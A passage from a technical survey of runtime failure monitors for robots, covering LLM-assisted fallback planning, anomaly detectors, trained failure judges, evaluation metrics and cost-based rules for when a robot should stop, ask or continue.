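### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

While the language model runs, the drone keeps moving and could fly past the last point from which it can reach the field. AESOP's planner prevents this. Each fallback has a recovery region, a set of states where the drone can safely remain, such as landed in the field. At every step, the planner computes one path to the goal and one to each of several recovery regions. All the paths must start with the same action, so a step towards the goal never makes those regions unreachable.

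The recovery paths must also share their first K time steps, where K is the longest delay the designer expects from the language model. After a novelty alarm, the drone follows this shared part, which usually means slowing down, so every fallback on the list is still possible when the answer arrives. If the answer is to continue, the drone speeds up again.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region within the planning horizon if the model of its motion is correct and the answer arrives within K. In 500 simulated emergencies, AESOP always reached the region the language model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. These figures do not measure whether the language model chose well.

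In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the novelty check. The drone slowed, the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. When another drone occupied the landing box, the test drone flew to a second box, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. The monitor's observations from normal operation included drones on the ground, so it was responding to their position on the boxes.

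The fast stage took about 0.053 seconds on a small onboard computer. That is 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet with step-by-step reasoning, which took 18.9 seconds on average, longer than the planner's 10-second horizon. The real drone used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds, about 58 times as long as the fast stage. For GPT-3.5, Sinha and colleagues set K, the longest delay the proof covers, to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of 500 trial queries. About one query in 20 could therefore take longer than K, although none did in the flights.

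### Accuracy of the two stages

The main accuracy tests used written scenarios for an imaginary air taxi. The fast stage classified 93% of them correctly with MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, and 94% with Mistral, which has about 7 billion. GPT-4, a much larger model, got 86% when asked to find the anomalies with step-by-step reasoning and no record of what was normal for this aircraft.

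The slow stage had to separate dangerous anomalies, such as a fighter jet, from harmless ones, such as a plane on a known flight path.

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies: chose a fallback | Harmless anomalies: chose a fallback | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 90% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% | 52% |

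The results in the table are from early 2024, and these models are now several generations old, so they don't show how a current model would score.

The fast stage did less well on the CARLA driving scenes. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, MPNet, the model with the 357-fold speed-up, caught 69% of the anomalies, while Mistral caught 95%. Mistral took 0.32 seconds per scene, which allows only about three checks a second. Both results relied on corrected object lists. With the object detector's own lists, Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%.

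### Hazards that never reach the language model

In AESOP, novelty decides when to ask and the language model decides whether the anomaly matters, so the robot uses a fallback only if both stages respond. Suppose the fast stage flags 95% of hazards and the language model recognises 89% of those. Together they catch 85%. With MPNet's 69%, they catch 61%, and even a perfect language model couldn't raise that above 69%. In return, if the fast stage flags 5% of normal scenes and the language model dismisses nine out of ten, only 0.5% lead to a fallback. (These rates come from different tests, so the combination is only an illustration.)

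The limit matters most for failures on familiar observations. If a gripper holds a nut slightly off-centre, an object detector will still report a gripper holding a nut. The text is the same as in a normal attempt, so the score stays low and the system never queries the language model. Describing the scene in words removes harmless variation, such as a shadow on the table, but also differences of a few millimetres.

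Even when the question reaches the language model, its general knowledge about danger doesn't include what a particular policy can do. In Fei and colleagues' tests, new lighting caused most of OpenVLA's attempts to fail, but few of OpenVLA-OFT's. A language model that receives only a description of the new lighting will give the same answer for both policies.

Elhafsi and colleagues recognise that the examples in a prompt convey a robot's abilities only indirectly and go out of date when the designers improve the robot. They suggest training the language model on data from the specific system, or giving it access to the robot's states and actions. A designer could also put the policy's measured success rates in the prompt. But a simple rule would work as well for the changes already measured, so the language model would be useful mainly for untested changes.

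Sinha and colleagues suggest the system could learn from each "harmless" answer and stop asking about the same thing. This would save queries, but one wrong answer would suppress every later alarm about that hazard.

### Comparing images without describing them

An image embedding avoids the errors that come from describing a scene in words. Sinha and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and caught 86% of the CARLA anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. They then removed from the stored data every route on which an anomaly appeared, so that the test roads were new. CLIP's false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because it responded to harmless visual change, as the novelty scores in the towel experiments did. The rate for Mistral's text embeddings rose from 5% to 19%.

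Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, looked for anomalies in parts of the image. They used DINOv2, a vision model that divides each image into 256 patches and gives each patch its own embedding. One version of their detector compares patches with those in stored normal images. The other first outlines the objects and averages the patch embeddings within each outline. Both then discard very small flagged areas, which are usually noise. (The paper's printed formula scores an image by its single best-matching pair of patches, so one familiar patch of road would hide everything else. To locate an anomaly, the detector must score each patch or object separately.)

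The table gives their results on the CARLA scenes, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two reported rates.

| Method | Anomalous images flagged | Normal images flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, given the image | 33% | 3% | 65% |
| Patches | 36% | 36% | 50% |
| Whole objects | 44% | 17% | 64% |

The patch version was no better than chance overall. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that it mainly detects visual novelty. When a Tesla Cybertruck carried traffic lights, for instance, the patch version sometimes flagged only the truck, which didn't appear in the normal images. The object version did better on the real semantic anomalies, but every method did poorly on stop signs on billboards. The object version detected 17% of them and GPT-4o detected 12%.

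In Sinha and colleagues' tests on scenes from the same source, the older GPT-4V caught 89% of anomalies with 10% false alarms. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at recognising the same kinds of scene, so differences in the prompts and image-labelling rules probably explain much of the gap.

### Models trained to judge robot failures

Other groups ask a vision-language model directly whether the robot has failed. Recorded failures were scarce, so Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) created their own in *AHA*. They made successful simulated demonstrations fail in seven ways, for example by leaving the gripper open, loosening the grip partway through, or shifting a target position. They trained a model on 49,000 of the resulting examples to classify whether a step had succeeded and, if not, explain why.

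AHA answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 100% of the failures that the same program had generated in a different simulator, but for only 64% of cases in RoboFail, a set of real-robot recordings. GPT-4o scored 55% on RoboFail, or 57% with five examples in its prompt. Duan and colleagues note that AHA's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) added real recordings to the training data. They turned successful recordings into failures by changing the instruction, so that the robot appeared to have moved the wrong object, or by replacing the final image with the first, so that nothing appeared to have happened. Guardian checks a plan before the robot starts and compares images from before and after each step. On RoboFail it classified 86% of steps correctly, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 25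 points lower on the same benchmark in Duan and colleagues' test, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. Using the prompting method from Sentinel's video questioning didn't improve GPT-4o's results on any of the three benchmarks.

Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per answer on a data-centre processor when it writes out its reasoning. A version that learned from written reasoning but answers directly takes 0.68 seconds and is only one or two percentage points less accurate. Either delay may be acceptable for a robot that pauses between steps. But because Guardian checks a step after it ends, it can prevent a failure only by rejecting a bad plan or by stopping one failed step from causing the next to fail.

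Pacaud and colleagues also tested a real robot that acted on the answers. It could retry up to three times after an alarm. In half of the attempts, a person moved or swapped an object while the robot was working. The counts below combine three tasks.

| Model checking the robot | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same base model, no failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
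| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Without training on failures, the checker helped when objects moved but lowered success on undisturbed attempts. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop to the checker being poor at telling success from failure. A drop of six successes in 60 attempts could be chance, but success fell on all three tasks. A checker that helps when things go wrong can therefore lower the success rate of a robot that usually succeeds.

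Guardian's advantage didn't carry over to a wider test. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. Most of the failures were natural rather than staged.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, averaged over sources |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 69% |
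| Guardian | 63% |
| RoboFAC-7B (trained on robot failures) | 51% |

Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised models with the base models they were built on, and all five did worse. They argue that manufactured failures can leave traces that a detector learns to recognise. This would also be consistent with AHA's perfect score on failures from its own generator. The test left out some of the most capable models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, which Larchenko and colleagues used to control a robot, so a current model may be able to score higher than 77%.

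The best models did well when an object had visibly moved or stayed put, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks where success depends on contact between parts. A nut resting at a slight angle on its peg is a similar problem. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the image to the region that determines the outcome raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

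In FailBench, 54% of attempts are failures. If a policy failed in only 10% of attempts, and a model correctly classified 77% of successes and 77% of failures, 73% of the model's alarms would be false. The bias towards "success" would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures. Runtime monitoring is harder still, because the monitor has to answer before the outcome is visible, while FailBench's models judge a recording of the finished attempt.

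## Testing a monitor and deciding when to stop, ask or continue

A designer can test a monitor silently, by recording its alarms while the policy finishes every attempt, or in action, by letting the alarms stop the robot or call a person. A silent test measures how well the alarms match the failures, but only a test in action can measure whether responding to them improves outcomes.

### Four kinds of test rollout

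A silent test needs successes and failures under both familiar and altered conditions. Römer and colleagues sort their rollouts into these four groups. The approximate counts below follow from their reported success rates.

| Task | Familiar, success | Familiar, failure | Altered, success | Altered, failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | 89 | 11 | 171 | 129 |
| Stacking blocks | 120 | 80 | 216 | 384 |
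| T-shaped block | 60 | 90 | 44 | 106 |

The two real tasks had no familiar test rollouts. Sorting had 11 familiar failures, so each one changes the detection rate for that group by 9 percentage points. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of the failures in a group, a designer needs to test it on 29 such failures and have it catch them all. If a policy fails in 5% of familiar attempts, collecting 29 familiar failures would take about 580 attempts.

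A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Before running anything, define success, set the time limit and choose the changes to the scene. Include changes that the policy usually copes with.
2. Keep training, calibration and test rollouts apart. Split them by whole rollout, and also by task if the monitor has to work on new tasks. Choose the threshold, the window length and every other setting without looking at the test rollouts.
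3. Let the policy finish each test attempt while the monitor runs without power to intervene. Save the score at every step, which makes it possible to try other thresholds later.
4. For each of the four cells, report the number of rollouts, the share flagged and the detection times.
5. Report the same figures for a plain timer, for random alarms and for a perfect detector of altered scenes.

Separate test rollouts matter because false-alarm rates tend to rise on new data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of rollouts. On held-out rollouts, the rate was about 7% with both of their policies for a simple monitor that measures how long the gripper has been nearly still. When they tested a monitor modelled on SAFE on new tasks, its rate reached 26.5%.

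Letting every attempt finish reveals outcomes that an interruption would hide, but if a failure could hurt someone, the designer has to run these tests in simulation or with harmless objects. Repeating each starting scene also helps, because it shows whether the same start can lead to different outcomes. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, the policy π0.5 made three attempts at each scene, and the outcomes disagreed in 39% to 60% of the scenes, depending on the task. No monitor could have reliably predicted the outcomes in those scenes from the first image.

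### When novelty detection looks like failure prediction

If nearly every altered rollout in a test set fails, a novelty detector will seem to predict failure. In the LIBERO-Plus results of Fei and colleagues, the policy UniVLA succeeded in 95.2% of unaltered attempts, 4.3% of attempts with a moved camera and 80.0% of attempts with a new background. Consider a test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered rollouts, and a detector that flags every altered scene and nothing else. If a flag counts as a prediction of failure and no flag as a prediction of success, the detector would be correct for about 95% of rollouts when the alteration is a moved camera, but about 58% when it is a new background.

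| Alteration in the test | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved camera | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| New background | 81% | 54% | 67% |

The detector flags unfamiliar observations equally well in both tests. It uses no information about how the attempt is going in either test, but a paper that tested it only with moved cameras could still report 95% accuracy at predicting failure.

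In both tests, the detector flags 100% of successes and 100% of failures in altered scenes, but 0% of failures in familiar scenes. It therefore doesn't predict failure, which would require flagging a higher percentage of failures than successes within each type of scene.

### Failed rollouts last longer

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded 262 failures, all of which ran to the time limit, so they tried a score that only counts the action chunks the robot has executed. Its AUROC was 1.000 in every split of the data, meaning every failure scored higher than every success. But the score is useless as a warning because it separates failures from successes only after the successes have finished.

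Römer and colleagues had already found that running totals, such as the one in STAC, detect failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. A score without a running total can also benefit from this difference, because a longer rollout has more chances to set off an alarm. In the first section's Square example, a 1% chance of an alarm at each of 19 decision points interrupted 17% of successes. The same random alarms, which use no information about the robot, would flag 39% of failures, because failures have 50 decision points. The balanced accuracy would be 61%.

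One remedy is to compare scores only over an early part of the rollout, while most successes are still running. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this for the monitor that measures how long the gripper has been nearly still, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The lower figure understates the monitor's performance if some failures had not begun by then. It also helps to compare the monitor with a timer, because a monitor that does no better than a timer adds nothing.

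### Timestep-wise accuracy

Römer and colleagues' timestep-wise accuracy, mentioned in the first section, combines accuracy and detection time:

TWA = ½ [ (1/N) Σ (1 − DTᵢ) + TNR ]

N is the number of failed rollouts, the sum is over those the monitor flags, DTᵢ is the detection time as a fraction of the time limit, and TNR is the true negative rate. A failure caught at the first step counts as 1, and one caught at the last step counts as 0, the same as a miss.

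| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | TWA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags every rollout at the first step | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flags whatever is still running at the last step | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never raises an alarm | 50% | None | 0.5 |

The middle row assumes that every success finishes before the limit. All three monitors are useless as warnings, and all three score 0.5, as the measure's inventors intended.

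Monitors with similar timestep-wise accuracy can still differ widely in balanced accuracy. On the rope-folding task, PCA-kmeans and FIPER had timestep-wise accuracies of 0.64 and 0.68, but balanced accuracies of 65% and 85%. PCA-kmeans scored nearly as well on the timestep-wise measure because it raised its alarms after 1% of the time limit, which is easy for a monitor that flags many rollouts straight away.

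The score also depends on the time limit. An alarm at step 200 scores 0.5 if the limit is 400 steps and 0.75 if the limit is 800. And the measure ignores when the failure happens, so an alarm at 30% of the limit, just after a glass has fallen, scores higher than an alarm at 50%, just before a glass would fall.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different measure, AUCPDT, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right), recall and detection time over all possible thresholds. Lower values are better. On a real task with cups, STAC scored better than action-chunk entropy on precision and recall alone (0.98 against 0.89, higher is better) but worse on AUCPDT (0.42 against 0.28) because its alarms came later. But AUCPDT doesn't remove the length problem. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, a fixed timer scored as a good monitor on this measure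 in three of four sets of rollouts.

### Fifty failures in 1,000 rollouts

Test sets usually contain far more failures than a useful robot would produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures, and the OpenVLA policy in Park and colleagues' tests succeeded in 51% of attempts. Suppose instead that a policy fails in 5% of 1,000 rollouts, giving 50 failures and 950 successes. The table applies the rates FIPER reached with two of its threshold types to these rollouts.

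| True positive rate, true negative rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.91, 0.65 | 46 | 333 | 12% |
| 0.72, 0.84 | 36 | 152 | 19% |

The general formula for the last column is

r = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)]

where p is the share of rollouts that fail. With OpenVLA's 49% failure rate, the first monitor's alarms would be right 71% of the time instead of 12%. (The FIPER rates come from tests with many altered scenes, so the false-alarm rate in a stable workplace could be lower.)

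Both settings have a balanced accuracy of 78%, but they suit different jobs. Moving from the stricter setting to the more sensitive one catches about 10 more failures and adds about 180 false alarms, or 19 for each extra failure caught. Those false alarms are worth accepting if a failure injures someone, but not if the robot only has to pick up a sock again.

### A rule based on costs

A designer can choose between continuing, asking and stopping by comparing their expected costs. Let r be the probability that the attempt will fail if the robot continues after this alarm. F is the cost of a failure, S is the cost of stopping and starting again, Q is the cost of asking a person, and h is the probability that help arrives in time and works. The expected costs are

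- continue: rF
- ask: Q + (1 − h)rF
- stop: S, if the robot can still stop before any harm is done

Asking is better than continuing when r > Q / (hF), and better than stopping when r < (S − Q) / [(1 − h)F]. If Q is small, this usually means continuing at low risk, asking at moderate risk and stopping at high risk. If Q is greater than hS, asking is never the best choice.

Designers should estimate r from silent tests under the conditions in which the robot will work. Because r is the share of alarms that are right, not the true positive rate, a monitor with a true positive rate of 91% may have an r of only 12%. A designer with a fixed amount of human time can instead limit the robot's requests for help, as in ThriftyDAgger, but the limit alone doesn't determine whether each request is worth making.

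### The green towel again

In Xu and colleagues' spill-cleaning task, the flow-matching policy failed in 24% of attempts with a green towel. Suppose a novelty monitor raises an alarm in every attempt with that towel, so r is 0.24. The remaining numbers are invented. Asking someone to watch the video and take over if necessary uses half a minute of their time on average, and starting again uses 2 minutes.

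| Cost of a failure | Chance that help works | Continue | Ask | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 80% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 minutes | 80% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 20 minutes | 10% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

In the top row, the spill is next to a laptop. Asking has the lowest expected loss, so the novelty alarm is worthwhile even though 76% of its alarms are false. In the middle row, the spill is on a bare table and a failure only means starting again. The robot should ignore the alarm, because asking is worthwhile only when r is above 31%. In the bottom row, the spill is again next to a laptop, but people rarely respond in time, so stopping is best.

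The chance h depends on more than speed. If the robot asks whether a green towel matters, most people won't know how this policy handles green towels. A person who can see the arm missing the spill and take control is more useful.

Speed is still a serious limit. In *Recova* (2026), a vision-language model watches the robot and decides whether it needs a recovery skill or a person. The median decision took 4.5 seconds, during which a robot that takes 20 steps per second would execute another 90 steps. If the robot can wait safely without moving, h rises, and the waiting time becomes part of Q.

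### When stopping only saves time

If failures do no damage, an alarm that stops the robot can save only the rest of a doomed attempt. The low limit on false alarms mentioned in the first section comes from this case. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which stopping breaks even:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d c (T − t) / (Δ + C)

Here d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, c is the time one step takes, T is the step at which failed attempts end without a monitor, and t is the average step at which correct alarms occur. The monitor therefore saves an average time of d c (T − t) per failure. A false alarm adds Δ + C, where Δ is the reset time minus the time left in the interrupted attempt, and C is the average time needed to complete the task from the start.

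The analysis measures effort in resets and counts a typical successful attempt as 0.1 resets. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of attempts on altered scenes. The monitor that measures how long the gripper has been nearly still caught 88% of those failures, at step 133 of 220 on average. Each correct alarm saved 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, while each false alarm added the equivalent of 1.24 resets. The monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Using it raised the effort per completed task by 0.08 resets, or 28%. A timer that stopped the robot at step 168 made almost no difference to the effort per completed task.

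If each failure also causes damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm comes early enough to prevent that damage, the break-even rate rises to about 11% and the same monitor becomes worth using. The timing assumption is generous, since few of these failures were still recoverable.

A monitor is also more likely to help when the policy fails more often. For a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts, the SAFE-style monitor lowered the cost of a completed task in its best test. On the two stronger policies, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found no monitor that was clearly better than leaving the robot alone. When they chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, the thresholds in five of eight set-ups were so high that no alarm went off in the test. Triggering a scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the cost of the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but they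 were still not clearly better than no alarms.

### Testing alarms followed by recovery

To measure whether acting on alarms raises success, a designer should run each starting scene once with the intervention and twice without it. Comparing the two runs without it shows how often the outcome changes by chance. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* uses this design on four simulated tasks, with 972 pairs of attempts each.

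Let b be the policy's normal success rate, ρ the share of failures that become successes with the intervention, and β the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

ρ(1 − b) − βb

On a task of hitting a block with a hammer, the policy succeeded in 54% of attempts without intervention (b). Intervening turned 63.5% of the failures into successes (ρ) and 29.1% of the successes into failures (β), for a net gain of 13.5 percentage points. A second attempt with no intervention turned 43.2% of the failures into successes and 36.8% of the successes into failures, so chance alone explains about two-thirds of the apparent rescues.

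| Trigger and response | Change in success, hammer task |
| --- | --- |
| Alarm, then pause | Under 2 points |
| Alarm, then learned correction | +13.5 points |
| Alarm, then return to an earlier arm position | +14.9 points |
| Timer, then return to an earlier arm position | +15.3 points |

The test of pausing used the first 324 pairs. The last three results are too close to rank, so neither the learned correction nor the monitor's check for stalled movement had a detectable advantage over moving the arm back at a fixed time. None of these three responses had a detectable benefit on the other tasks. On one of those tasks, returning to an earlier position appeared to turn more successes into failures than chance would.

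The more often a policy succeeds, the harder it is for an intervention to help. The intervention breaks even when ρ is 1.2 times β for a policy that succeeds 54% of the time, and 19 times β for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

### Testing alarms followed by a question

A robot can get information from a person that no recovery movement can provide. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting physical help. The policy samples ten possible action sequences, and a world model predicts the result of each. One vision-language model describes these results, and another estimates the probability that each description matches the instruction, with "none of the above" always included as an option.

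Conformal prediction then selects every option that is plausible enough. If only one action remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks the user which one they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and later trains on the correction. Yuan and colleagues calibrated the selection on 80 scene-instruction pairs to include the right option at least 85% of the time. A robot that asked about everything would also meet that target, so the rate of unnecessary questions matters as much as meeting the target.

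One real task was to put a cup in one of two bins. With clear instructions, using a vision-language model to choose among the policy's actions raised success by 45 percentage points over the policy alone. With ambiguous ones, such as "move the cup to a bin", the gain was only 15 points. Letting the robot ask added another 15. There were only 20 attempts with each kind of instruction, so that last gain amounts to three attempts. (The paper's introduction gives the improvement in ambiguous cases as 30%.)

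Yuan and colleagues measured workload as the share of steps that needed a person, and compared their system with two others. In HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes over at will. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several versions of its policy disagree.

| Task | Act, ask or learn | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup into a bin (real) | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole (real) | 5% | 6% | 26% |
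| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The comparison counts a question as one step, which is 0.5% of a 200-step attempt. But at 10 steps per second, a question that takes five seconds to read and answer uses as much time as 50 steps. The table also leaves out the time that people spend watching in HG-DAgger, and including it would probably favour the new system. Minutes of human attention per completed task would be a fairer measure.

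*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, defines the intervention rate as the average share of steps during which the robot has stopped or is asking for help. It recommends reporting this rate along with the success rate, the details of the detector and the calibration data. Without the calibration details, a low rate could mean that the robot rarely needs help or that the threshold is too high.

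### Shared benchmarks

Comparing monitors from different papers requires testing them on the same data. FailBench, described in the previous section, draws on many sources because a benchmark from one laboratory covers only that laboratory's robots, tasks and labels. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the outcome labels from the sources, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose labels were wrong or unclear.

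However, FailBench can't test most of the monitors in this field, because its data for each attempt includes only an instruction, images or video, and the outcome, with no policy features or sampled action chunks. Two of its sources include only the first and last images. FailBench also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes.

Researchers often test runtime monitors in the LIBERO simulations. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, checked five benchmarks for tasks that a policy can solve by a shortcut, statistically insignificant differences, gradual overfitting and dependence on the source of the training data. LIBERO failed several of these checks, while RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 failed fewer. The audit was about policies, but its results also matter for monitors because a policy that relies on a shortcut may fail in ways that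 are unusually easy or hard to detect.

A benchmark for runtime monitors would need all four kinds of rollout, with the policy's features and a batch of sampled action chunks at every decision point. Agia and colleagues shared rollouts on a small scale, and Römer and colleagues reused them. Replaying recorded rollouts tests every monitor on the same attempts, but it can make slow monitors look faster than they are. Seligmann and colleagues used replays for three existing methods because they were too slow to run on the robot. A fair comparison would add each monitor's computing time to its detection time.
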